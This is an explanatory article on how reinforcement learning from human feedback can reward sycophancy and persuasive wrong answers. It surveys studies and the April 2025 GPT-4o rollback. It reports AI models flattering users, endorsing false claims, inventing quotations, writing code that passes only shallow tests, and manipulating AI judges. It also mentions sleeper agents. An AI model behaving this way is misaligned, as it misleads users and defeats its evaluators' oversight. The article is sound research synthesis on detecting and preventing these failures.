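# How models can game human feedback: sycophancy and persuasive wrong answers in RLHF

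## Why training on human approval can reward wrong answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, chiefly large language models, on people's judgments of the systems' outputs. Its current form dates from 2017. Chatbot developers adopted it because people can often recognise a good answer more easily than they can write one or define one in code. The method rewards answers that people approve of, but people sometimes approve of wrong answers. A model can therefore score well in training by producing more of these, without becoming more accurate. Research on this problem has concentrated on two failures, sycophancy and persuasive wrong answers. A sycophantic model endorses a user's claim, preference or self-assessment when it should correct the user. A persuasive wrong answer is an incorrect output that a person accepts because of how the model argues or presents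 it.

### From human judgments to a training score

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) surveys the method's weaknesses and divides RLHF into three steps.

1. The developer draws answers from a language model and collects human judgments of them. Typically a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one.
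2. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. It gives every answer a number, the reward. In the usual formula, named after Bradley and Terry, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + exp(−(reward of A − reward of B))). Equal rewards mean even odds, and a lead of 0.5 means that A wins about 62% of comparisons.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers earn high rewards, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the original model.

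In practice developers repeat the cycle, collecting fresh judgments on the new model's answers.

The judgments may come from paid annotators, who compare or rate outputs, or from a product's users. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, a post about a faulty April 2025 ChatGPT update, describes a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. Unlike annotators, who usually judge a stranger's conversation, users judge replies to their own questions and often to their own opinions.

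Correctness, approval and the reward model's score are easy to confuse. Correctness is whether an answer is right, approval is whether a human judge accepts or prefers it, and the score is a prediction of approval. The training step directly raises only the score. The score can differ from approval because training pushes the language model towards unusual answers on which the reward model has little data. Casper and colleagues note that without the penalty for drifting, language models often learn to produce nonsense that scores well. People can recognise the nonsense, so new human judgments can correct this kind of error. But when approval differs from correctness, new judgments from the same people tend to repeat the mistake, and a test of the finished model that relies on human ratings will miss it too.

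### The claim and the argument for it

Casper and colleagues write that "humans can be misled, so their evaluations can be gamed." Because the reward model learns from human approval, they argue, a language model can exploit the difference between what is good and what people rate as good.

- **Careless mistakes.** Annotators get tired or hurry, especially when their pay depends on the number of examples they finish.
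- **Missing information.** In one experiment, people judged a simulated robot hand from flat images. The hand learned to move into their line of sight to the object instead of grasping it, and the images did not let them tell the difference.
- **Tasks too hard to judge.** Some outputs defeat an evaluator who has all the information and plenty of time.

The answer itself can also mislead evaluators. Even attentive, well-informed evaluators may base their verdict on a feature, such as a confident tone, that the model can change without making the answer more correct. The categories overlap. The robot hand fooled its judges because they lacked information, and a hard task leaves more room for a misleading answer.

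Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. People approve some wrong outputs.
2. Their errors are systematic, so a reward model learns them.
3. Optimisation favours outputs that exploit the errors.

All three conditions have to hold. If annotators erred only at random, a model would have little to exploit, and if optimisation were weak, a flawed reward would change its behaviour very little.

### Do people approve of wrong answers?

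In an early study, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), labellers looked for flaws in summaries of longer texts, with no time limit. Another labeller had planted a hard-to-detect flaw in some of the summaries. Labellers found the planted flaw 27% of the time when working alone and 45% of the time when they could also read critiques written by an AI model. Casper and colleagues cite the study as showing that raters missed over half of the critical errors. Labellers also gave model-written summaries a higher average rating when unaided, 5.6 out of 7 compared with 4.9 when they had the critiques. The instructions told labellers to read only as much of the source text as they needed, so some of the misses may be due more to light reading than to deception.

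Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, studied how firmly annotators hold the preferences they report. The experiment used a psychology design called choice blindness, in which researchers secretly swap a person's choice and watch for a reaction. Fifty people recruited on Prolific each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. After four of these choices, the next page showed the response they had rejected, told them they had selected it as the better one, and asked them to explain why. Participants failed to object in 91% of the 200 swapped trials, and 39 of the 50 missed all four swaps. In 21% of the trials, their explanations drew on the content of the substituted response. One participant chose a sensible account of why people call Lucifer the morning star, then praised the substituted response, which stated that Lucifer is a planet, as specific and accurate.

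That example is a clear case of approval for a wrong answer, but the headline figure does not measure how often this happens. The swap came after the choice, so the original choice may have been sound, and ordinary annotation involves no swap. Wu's page also showed only one response, which made the swap harder to notice. Still, the experiment undermines the assumption that choosing one of two answers reflects a settled judgment. Participants' choices matched the existing labels for the same pairs only 56.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

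### When mistakes become a reward

Inconsistent judgments alone do not make a reward model prefer wrong answers. If annotators pick the correct answer in 80% of comparisons and err at random in the rest, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the correct answer a reward about 1.4 higher than the wrong one. More noise shrinks this lead, but the correct answer stays ahead until errors reach half of all comparisons. Wu trained reward models on a public set of human comparisons after flipping some of the labels at random. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The average margin between preferred and rejected answers halved when about 16% of labels were flipped for a small reward model and 33% for a larger one.

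Which pairs were mislabeled mattered much more. Flipping the labels on the closest 30% of pairs nearly destroyed the signal, while flipping the 30% with the widest margins left it largely intact. Tone and presentation probably also sway a judge most when the call is close.

Annotators' errors make the reward favor wrong answers only if they lean in one direction. If annotators choose the answer that agrees with a user's mistake in 62% of comparisons, the fitted reward for that answer is 0.5 higher than for the alternative. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind makes the estimate of this difference more precise but doesn't correct the bias.

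There is good evidence that annotators' errors are systematic. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects findings that annotators favour longer answers and answers that match a user's beliefs, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites research showing that disagreement between annotators often follows patterns. Some disagreement is not error, however. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that one reader may want the detailed answer that another finds too long.

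*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that whether the mean reward favours agreement or correction depends on the average log-odds of agreement beating correction, taken over pairs that contain one answer of each kind. Agreement can win most of these pairs and still have the lower mean reward. Suppose it gets 55% of the votes in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% in the tenth, where the correction is excellent. The average log-odds is then about −0.28, so the mean reward favours correction.

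Shapira and colleagues offer two possible reasons why annotators lean towards agreement. The agreeing answer may feel more supportive, or the annotator may share the user's misconception. They conjecture from the second reason that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. If so, user feedback would be riskier than annotator feedback, but they did not test the conjecture.

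### How optimisation amplifies the error

Shapira and colleagues also derive the condition under which training makes a bad trait more common. For a single prompt and a fixed reward function, suppose training maximises reward minus the penalty for drifting. In the ideal result, each answer's original probability is multiplied by exp(β·reward), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Here β is the optimisation pressure. At β = 0 nothing changes, and larger values favour high-reward answers more steeply.

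Now divide the answers into those with the trait, say agreement with the user's mistake, and those without it. Let p be the original share with the trait. Let m1 be the average of exp(β·reward) among answers with the trait, and m0 the average among the others. After training, the share with the trait is

p·m1 / (p·m1 + (1 − p)·m0).

Subtracting p gives the change:

p·(1 − p)·(m1 − m0) / (p·m1 + (1 − p)·m0).

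Everything here is positive except possibly m1 − m0, so the trait spreads exactly when m1 exceeds m0.

Suppose 30% of the original answers agree with the mistake, and each of these gets a reward of 1, while each correction gets 0.5. At β = 1, m1 is e, or about 2.72, and m0 is about 1.65. The share of answers that agree with the mistake rises to 0.82 / (0.82 + 1.15), or about 41%. At β = 4, it reaches 76%. The table compares this case with some others.

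| Original share agreeing | Reward for agreement | Reward for correction | Share at β = 1 | Share at β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | 0.5 | 41% | 76% |
| 30% | 0.5 | 1 | 21% | 5% |
| 1% | 1 | 0.5 | 1.6% | 7% |
| 99% | 1 | 0.5 | 99.4% | 99.9% |

When correcting the user gets a higher reward than agreeing, the same pressure reduces agreement, so stronger optimisation is not harmful in itself. When p is close to 0 or 1, the factor p·(1 − p) is tiny and the share barely changes. Shapira and colleagues infer that a model is largely safe from the effect if it is confident in its own answer whatever the user believes. But this holds only under moderate pressure. With the rewards in the table's third row, a trait that starts at 1% reaches about 60% at β = 10. Only a trait that the model never produces cannot be amplified in this way.

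The condition compares averages of exponentials, which a few very high rewards can dominate. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers get a reward of 0 and the tenth, which is unusually convincing, gets 2, while every correction gets 0.5. Agreement has a lower mean reward than correction (0.2 versus 0.5), and at β = 1 its share stays at about 30%. At β = 4 its share rises to about 95%, nearly all of it from the convincing answers. A reward model that scores correct answers higher on average can therefore still make rare, persuasive errors common when optimization is strong.

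Best-of-N selection has a similar effect without further training. The developer draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. If 30% of answers agree and every agreeing answer outscores every correction, a developer who draws four answers keeps an agreeing one with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, again about 76%. The reward score can also rise with N without the answers improving. In Wu's experiment with half the labels flipped, the reward model carried no information about preferences. Its scores still rose steadily with N, though a reward model trained on the original labels rated its picks no better than random draws.

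The derivation assumes unlimited preference data and training that reaches the ideal solution exactly, neither of which holds in practice. It also does not establish whether real rewards meet the condition. Shapira and colleagues found that public reward models favour agreement on a sizeable minority of test prompts, and propose a correction to the reward that would cancel the amplification.

### Is the limitation fundamental, and is it specific to RLHF?

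Casper and colleagues call a problem tractable if better practice within RLHF could reasonably address it, and fundamental if overcoming it would take a method that is not a form of RLHF. They expect improved methods to ease even the fundamental problems without fully solving them. Their Appendix B gives one sentence of justification for calling misled evaluators a fundamental problem: human fallibility "cannot fully be overcome, especially against optimization pressure from the learned policy". The policy is the language model in training.

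The first half of that sentence is not enough to explain the distinction. According to the same appendix, careless mistakes "can never fully be overcome" either, but they count as tractable because better working conditions and quality checks reduce them. The two cases differ in optimisation pressure. A model can learn to cause more of the annotator errors that depend on an answer's content, but it does not learn to cause the slips of a tired annotator.

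"Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" describes its distinction between tractable and fundamental problems as soft, and it lists sycophancy under both. The fundamental problem is that evaluators can be misled. The tractable one is that some evaluators have harmful biases and opinions, which the paper suggests addressing by selecting and training evaluators better. Both placements make sense. Careful selection could remove annotators who reward flattery of their own politics, but the remaining annotators would still have weaknesses for a model to find. The paper also states that, as of 2023, the extent to which RLHF causes sycophancy was unclear.

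More seriously, humans may not be the source of the difficulty. *Institutional AI* (2026) extends the "fundamental" label to training on AI feedback, arguing that a model can manipulate an AI judge too. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) reports an experiment with no human judge. A small language model answered grade-school maths problems, judged its own answers without seeing the solutions, and trained on its verdicts. The share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. On a smaller test sample, the share of wrong answers that the original judge accepted rose from 65% to 89%, which showed that the wrong answers had become more convincing. Wen and colleagues had earlier reported a similar effect with human judges.

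Zhou then kept the training algorithm and data and changed only the reward, so that an answer earned credit for matching the known solution. The inflation disappeared and accuracy rose slightly, so the inflation came from the judge's verdicts rather than the optimisation method. Much of the gap between acceptance and accuracy arose because Zhou had the model answer without writing out its reasoning, which kept accuracy low and left many wrong answers to make more persuasive. When the model could reason first, the gap shrank from about 74 percentage points to between 9 and 13.

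Other work with AI judges fits the same account. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) states that training can reinforce a flawed pattern only when the model produces it and the judge rewards it. These two conditions correspond to p and to m1 and m0 above. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that a difference of degree in the judge can become a rule in the model trained on its judgments. The problem therefore applies to training on fallible judgment in general, including the human judgment used in RLHF.

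The "fundamental" label is therefore accurate, but the problem can sometimes be prevented with a small change to the training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model under prolonged training learned to get its AI evaluator to answer "Yes" to incorrect solutions, and its accuracy collapsed. Giving the evaluator the true answer on 1% of prompts prevented the collapse. A reward that uses known answers goes beyond pure RLHF by Casper and colleagues' definition, but only slightly in this case. The fix only works where someone already knows the right answer to at least some of the prompts, and often nobody does for the advice, analysis and long arguments that people ask language models to write.

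## Sycophancy: do human judgments favour agreement over truth?

Agreeing with a user is sycophantic only when the user is wrong. Suppose one user tells a chatbot that the Earth orbits the Sun, another says that the Great Wall of China is visible from space, and both get the reply "Yes, that's right." The first reply is accurate, but the second is sycophantic because it confirms a false claim. A test that only counts how often a model agrees with its users would treat both replies the same.

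In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) build their measurements around this difference. They label each user claim as valid, invalid or one of several categories in between, and judge the reply accordingly. "Remote work is more productive" is contested, so a good reply gives both sides. The model cannot check "My boss yelled at me today" and has no particular reason to dispute it. A reply can also be sycophantic without saying "yes". In one of their examples, a user asks how vaccines cause autism, and a reply that calls the science "complex and still debated" fails to correct the false premise.

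### What annotators rewarded

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) is the founding study of whether human judgments cause sycophancy. The researchers first tested five assistants, all since superseded, by replying to each answer, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions and GPT-4 on 42%, and the assistants abandoned correct answers more often than they fixed wrong ones.

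To look for a cause, the researchers used HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which crowd-workers chose the more helpful of two responses. GPT-4 compared the responses in 15,000 of these pairs on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, better written or closer to the user's beliefs. Each feature was scored +1 if it favoured the first response, −1 if it favoured the second and 0 for a tie. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, which used a weighted sum of these scores to estimate the probability that the crowd-worker had picked the first response. On pairs not used to fit it, the regression predicted the choice correctly 71.3% of the time, about as well as a large reward model trained on the same data.

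When two responses were tied on all other features, no single feature changed a response's chance of being picked by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, although an authoritative tone was sometimes stronger. Truthfulness also raised a response's chances. But the regression fits one weight for agreement across the whole dataset, so it cannot separate a preference for responses that confirm false beliefs from a preference for responses that agree with true ones.

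### Optimising against the Claude 2 reward model

Sharma and colleagues next examined the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. It had learned from human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness, so its scores do not reflect human approval alone.

Optimising against the preference model had mixed effects on sycophancy. In one task, the user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, and the test was whether the model went along with the error despite knowing the real author. This became less common under best-of-N selection, in which the preference model chose among up to 32 answers from a version of Claude 1.3, but more common during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. Biased feedback, meaning warmer comments on a text that the user claims to like, also increased during that training. The model was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning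 began, which suggests that earlier training stages contributed too.

The researchers also put a request for truthful answers in front of each conversation the reward model scored. The same model then selected less sycophantic answers, so it could evidently detect sycophancy better than its ordinary scores suggested.

In a further test on 266 misconceptions, the researchers compared a sycophantic answer, which argued for the misconception, with two kinds of correction. The reward model scored the sycophantic answer above a bare correction, such as "That seems wrong to me," 95% of the time. A correction that explained the error usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

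Those percentages come from a reward model's scores, not people's choices, and the sycophantic answers were not typical. The researchers told a model to deceive people subtly, drew 4,096 answers per misconception and kept the one that another reward model scored highest. They did not select the explained corrections this way. The 95% comparison was between a paragraph of argument and a single sentence, so length and detail may account for much of the result. The difficulty scale is also rough, because it ranks misconceptions by how likely Claude 2 rated them to be true. The hardest group includes debatable claims, such as that processed food has made human diets worse, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the 266 statements may be true.

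They also asked crowd-workers to choose between the sycophantic answers and corrections that came with explanations. Five people judged each pair and were told not to look anything up. They generally chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These crowd-workers were judging someone else's conversation, so their errors reflect the difficulty of spotting a deceptive argument more than the pleasure of being agreed with.

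Comparing the Claude 2 reward model with an ideal one, which always selects a truthful answer if any is available, better shows how much the Claude 2 reward model itself contributed to sycophancy. The researchers again drew 4,096 answers per misconception from the deceptive model. On the hardest misconceptions, the ideal reward model selected a sycophantic answer about 25% of the time, because none of the answers drawn refuted the claim. The Claude 2 reward model did so about 75% of the time. So for roughly half of the hardest misconceptions, a truthful answer was available but the Claude 2 reward model scored a sycophantic one higher. Across the whole set, selection with the Claude 2 reward model still made the deceptive model's answers more truthful than they were without selection.

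### How much of the agreement was appropriate?

Annotators seldom see the best of 4,096 deceptive answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, most of them at Meta, examined people's choices in three existing datasets. The first, HH-RLHF, was also used in the 2023 regression. The second, Chatbot Arena, collects votes from users of a public website for comparing models. In the third, Community Alignment, annotators in five countries chose among four responses at a time.

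An AI grader scored each response from 0 (strongly challenges the user) to 6 (explicitly validates the user). It also judged whether the user's claim deserved agreement. On 299 test items, its judgements of whether agreement was inappropriate matched the majority of three human labellers 92% of the time. The table gives the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable response, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

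| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, the preference for agreement is much stronger on valid factual claims than on invalid moral ones, which is how sensible annotators would behave. Chatbot Arena looks worse, since its voters favoured agreement most strongly when the user's moral claim was invalid. Community Alignment's annotators leaned slightly towards disagreement.

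Chatbot Arena voters picked whichever answer they personally liked, HH-RLHF crowd-workers judged as if they had written the request, and Community Alignment was designed to capture diverse values. The Arena result fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that people are most biased when they judge replies to their own prompts. But the datasets also differ in their topics and in the models that wrote the responses, so the comparison cannot establish whether the conjecture is right.

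A stricter count includes only inappropriate agreement. In HH-RLHF, only the preferred response was sycophantic in 8.8% of comparisons, and only the rejected response was in 6.4%. So when exactly one response was sycophantic, people chose it about 58% of the time, compared with 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment.

These preferences are weak, but strong optimisation can amplify them. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a 58% win rate corresponds to a reward lead of about 0.32. If every sycophantic answer had that lead, and 30% of a model's answers were sycophantic at the start, the share would rise to about 37% at β = 1 and 60% at β = 4. These figures illustrate scale and are not a forecast, because real rewards vary from answer to answer and the 58% does not control for other qualities such as style.

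The two studies are compatible. The 2023 regression measured how much annotators rewarded agreement on average, and much of that reward may have gone to agreement with claims that deserved it. The misconception test measured how a reward model scores unusually persuasive falsehoods, which ordinary preference data rarely contains. The newer study weakens the simple explanation that annotators like flattery and models learn to supply it.

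Even when annotators tend to prefer agreement with valid claims and correction of invalid ones, a reward model trained on their choices can learn to favour agreement in general. Suppose four in five user claims are valid, and annotators pick the agreeing answer 60% of the time when the claim is valid and 45% of the time when it is invalid. Agreement then wins 57% of all comparisons, so a reward model that cannot tell valid claims from invalid ones will reward agreement with both. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not train models on the datasets to test it. The size of the effect depends on how well the reward model can distinguish valid claims from invalid ones.

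### Do reward models favour agreement with false beliefs?

Shapira and colleagues tested whether public reward models score agreement above truth. In each prompt, the user either suggested a wrong answer to a factual question ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure") or disputed the model's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then compared the average scores of the two groups.

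The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts, slightly more often when the user disputed the first reply than when the user suggested an answer. The reward models therefore favoured correction on most prompts, but on a large minority they would push a language model towards the user's error. Because the researchers instructed a model to write both kinds of answer, the score gap may differ from the gap among answers a model would give without such instructions.

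They then checked whether the gap predicts behaviour, as their amplification condition implies. They used one model's answers to sort the prompts by whether agreement or correction had scored higher, then ran best-of-N selection on another model. As N increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on those where correction had. A single reward model can favour agreement on some prompts and correction on others, which helps to explain why optimising against the Claude 2 reward model gave mixed results. Across all the prompts, a version of the language model trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the version without it.

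### When users are the judges

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how people rate advice about their own lives. In their experiment, 800 people talked to an AI model for eight turns about a real conflict from their past. Some talked to a model that endorsed their actions, and others to one that disapproved.

Participants rated the endorsing model's responses about half a point higher on a seven-point scale. They trusted it more and rated themselves about 0.6 points more likely to return to it. They were also more convinced that they had been in the right and less willing to apologise or make amends. Two further experiments, with 1,605 people, gave similar results. In those, participants imagined themselves as a person in a conflict adapted from a Reddit forum whose members had judged that person to be in the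 wrong, so the advice participants preferred contradicted outsiders' judgment.

The experiments had no neutral condition, so some of the preference may be a dislike of criticism rather than a liking for endorsement. The distinction matters little for training, because either motive leads people to rate the endorsing answer higher. Cheng and colleagues did not train a model on these ratings, but the faulty ChatGPT update a year earlier shows what can happen when a developer uses similar feedback.

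OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Three days later, the company began restoring the previous version. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* gave a fuller account on 2 May 2025. It said the update had combined several changes, including the new thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal. The company believed that together these changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It added that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable responses and had probably amplified the shift.

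The checks before release had not stopped it. The new model did well on standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and sided with the users. Like the new reward signal, the user trial relied largely on whether people liked the replies, so it was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy.

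The episode is limited evidence about cause, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that isolated the thumbs-up signal from the other changes, which affected memory and the freshness of the training data. The account does show that the developer's existing reward restrained sycophancy until other signals diluted it. User approval was one part of the reward, and its weight affected how sycophantic the model became.

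### Personal context and newer models

A model can also become more sycophantic without further training. Many assistants add a user profile or earlier conversations before each new question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how this affects sycophancy in 14 models. They wrote 3,298 messages from invented people, each designed to get a model to endorse a false, distorted or disputed claim.

Putting a one-paragraph profile of the matching person directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by about 7 percentage points on average. Somebody else's profile made little difference, and a long conversation about science and mathematics slightly lowered the rate, so extra text alone does not explain the increase. The model's parameters were the same with and without the profile, so the profile is a separate cause from training, although training may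 determine how strongly a model responds to it. The invented people state their views more plainly than real users do, and the researchers expect a smaller effect in ordinary use.

The same experiment compares fairly recent models. The table shows how often seven of them agreed inappropriately, averaged over medium-stakes and high-stakes messages.

| Model | Without a profile | With the matching profile |
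|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5% | 8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 21% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 28% | 46% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 41% | 62% |
| Grok-4 | 42% | 47% |

Two models in the table are far less sycophantic than GPT-4o, so sycophancy at its level is clearly avoidable. The experiment does not show which differences in training are responsible. The messages were designed to provoke sycophancy, so the rates do not measure how often it occurs in everyday conversations. Models gave in more often when the user seemed closed to disagreement (34% on average without a profile) than when the message invited criticism (14%).

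Developers have since released stronger models than any of the 14. Anthropic reports in its 2026 system card for one later model, Claude Sonnet 5, that sycophancy "markedly improved" over Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also found a slight increase in "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. The test behind the table would not detect this failure because none of its 3,298 messages contains a valid claim, so a model that disagreed with everything would get a perfect score.

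## Persuasive wrong answers: does RLHF make errors harder to catch?

Sycophantic answers appeal to what a user already believes or wants to hear, but people also approve wrong answers to questions on which they have no opinion. Someone checking a program usually has no stake in whether it works, but may still approve a faulty one because it looks professional and runs on the examples they try. A model trained on these judgments could learn to make errors that are harder to catch.

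Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this possibility in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They use the term "unintended sophistry" for when a model gets better at passing off wrong answers as right without its developers intending it. Earlier studies had mostly made models deceptive on purpose. Sharma and colleagues, for instance, collected arguments for misconceptions by telling a model to deceive people. Other researchers trained "sleeper agents", models that write flawed code whenever a trigger appears in the prompt. These experiments show what a misleading model can do, but not whether ordinary training would produce one. To find out, Wen and colleagues used what they called "a standard RLHF pipeline", a description that other researchers later disputed.

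### How the experiment worked

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers cut each question down to two options, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to pick one and argue for it. In the programming task, the model wrote Python programs to solve problems from a benchmark called APPS. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem. There was an average of 34 tests per problem.

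Both language models had about seven billion parameters, which was small even in 2024. The researchers first trained them to imitate human-written answers or correct programs, then used PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of answers to QuALITY questions and the other on Chatbot Arena votes.

For programming, the researchers had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they wrote a rule that rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem. They based this on a pilot study in which human evaluators had relied on two or three simple tests per program. The rule approximated human judgment fairly well. Its results correlated with evaluators' judgments at 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two evaluators and 0.49 between evaluators' judgments and actual correctness.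 But the reward was not learned from human feedback, so this part of the experiment is not strictly RLHF.

The researchers then hired people to judge the outputs. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer about a reading passage, which they could consult. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. Judges earned more money for correct verdicts. The researchers had dropped applicants who did badly in a trial round, and they did not tell the judges whether an output came from before or after training.

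### More approval without more accuracy

Judges approved of the trained models' outputs more often in all three settings, while correctness barely changed. In the Chatbot Arena setting, correctness fell by 1.8 percentage points, according to figures reproduced in *The Policy Cliff* (2025). The table shows the change in approval in percentage points and the judges' mistakes before and after training. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that judges accepted as correct.

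| Setting | Approval | Judges' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, QuALITY reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase cannot be due to training removing the easy errors and leaving the hard ones. With the QuALITY reward model, judges were wrong more than half the time after training.

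The judges spent at least as long checking the trained model's work as the original model's. They used the full three minutes on both versions' answers to reading questions, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540). The error rate rose for at least 71% of judges in every setting, so the result did not come from a few gullible people. The programming result is the weakest statistically because it rests on ten people. If training had made no difference, an increase that large would still have appeared about 5% of the time.

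At an ordinary reading speed, a person reads about a fifth of the passage in three minutes, so the reading task measures how convincing an answer is to a judge who can only partly check it. The researchers did not test whether more time or more skilled judges would shrink the effect.

### What made the wrong answers convincing

The reading model invented evidence even before training, but that evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. After training, its inventions were more plausible. On a question about open-access publishing, it defended the wrong option with a made-up quotation full of economic statistics, and the judge cited the statistics as the reason for agreeing. The trained model also picked real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer. Its fallacies were subtler, and it argued consistently for one option, whereas before training it had sometimes switched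 from defending one option to defending the other, which made its errors easier to catch.

Wrong programs from the untrained model typically failed the first test a judge wrote. Some of the trained model's wrong programs passed all the judge's tests, even when they did worse on the full set. In one pair, the trained model's program passed 27% of the full tests and the untrained model's passed 58%, yet the judge caught only the untrained model's error. The trained model's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so judges who could not follow the code had to rely on testing. These programs contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that judges look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

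The programming task rewarded the model for passing simple tests. A model can learn to do that without representing anything about the people who will later check its work, so "misleading" here describes the effect on judges and does not imply intent.

### A control and a failed detector

To test whether the flawed rewards were responsible, Wen and colleagues trained more models on true correctness and had people judge their outputs on 160 of the 250 questions in each task. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate increased far less than it had with the flawed rewards. For programming, this is good evidence that the flawed rewards caused the problem. The reading control is harder to interpret because its reward didn't depend on the model's argument, so the model had no incentive to argue well. Judges often found its explanations unconvincing and marked themselves unsure, which would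 limit false positives whether or not training for human approval had caused the original increase.

The researchers also tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. In earlier work, a probe had scored 99.3% at detecting a sleeper agent's flawed programs, where guessing scores 50%. A similar probe did little better than guessing on the model trained with the two-test reward, even after the researchers tuned it and kept its best score.

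"Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" concludes that a method that catches deliberately planted deception may miss the unintended kind. One plausible reason is that a sleeper agent must recognize its trigger to act on it, which creates an internal signal that a probe can detect. A small model that has only learned to write programs that pass simple tests may have no internal sign that a particular program is wrong.

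### Faults in the reading experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this work and ended up auditing its code. They published their findings in December 2025 as *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The most serious faults were in the reading task. Both reward models received only the question, the two options and the model's answer with its argument. Without the passage, they had almost no way to distinguish a true argument from a merely plausible one.

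The code cut the language model's input to 482 tokens, so the model received only part of the passage. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to settle the answer, and it classified about 88% as insufficient. When that information is missing, the model can do little except guess and then argue for its guess.

When the auditors reran the original code, their trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time. The starting model that Wen and colleagues released already chose B in 88.5% of cases. If the right answers are split evenly between A and B, a model that always gives the same letter scores about 50% regardless of how well it reads. Flat accuracy in this task may therefore be weak evidence of what RLHF does to a model that can improve.

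The auditors then repaired the Chatbot Arena setting. They gave the full story to both the language model and the reward model, switched to Llama 3.1 8B, which can handle much longer texts, and had it reason before answering rather than after. Reward and accuracy then rose together, and accuracy went from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, accuracy had stayed at about 50%.

Adding the missing story may not fully explain this reversal, because the new prompts also described a checker that marks each quotation as verified or unverified. Such a checker exposes invented quotations, one of the tactics that had worked on the human judges.

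In another run, the auditors kept the new model and prompts but removed the full story again. Accuracy stayed near chance, but they no longer saw reward hacking, which they defined as reward rising while accuracy falls. The missing information therefore cannot explain the original pattern by itself, although their summary attributes the hacking "entirely" to it. The change of model or prompts must also have mattered, but they did not test which. Their definition is also narrow, because a model whose reward rises while its accuracy stays flat may still be getting more persuasive.

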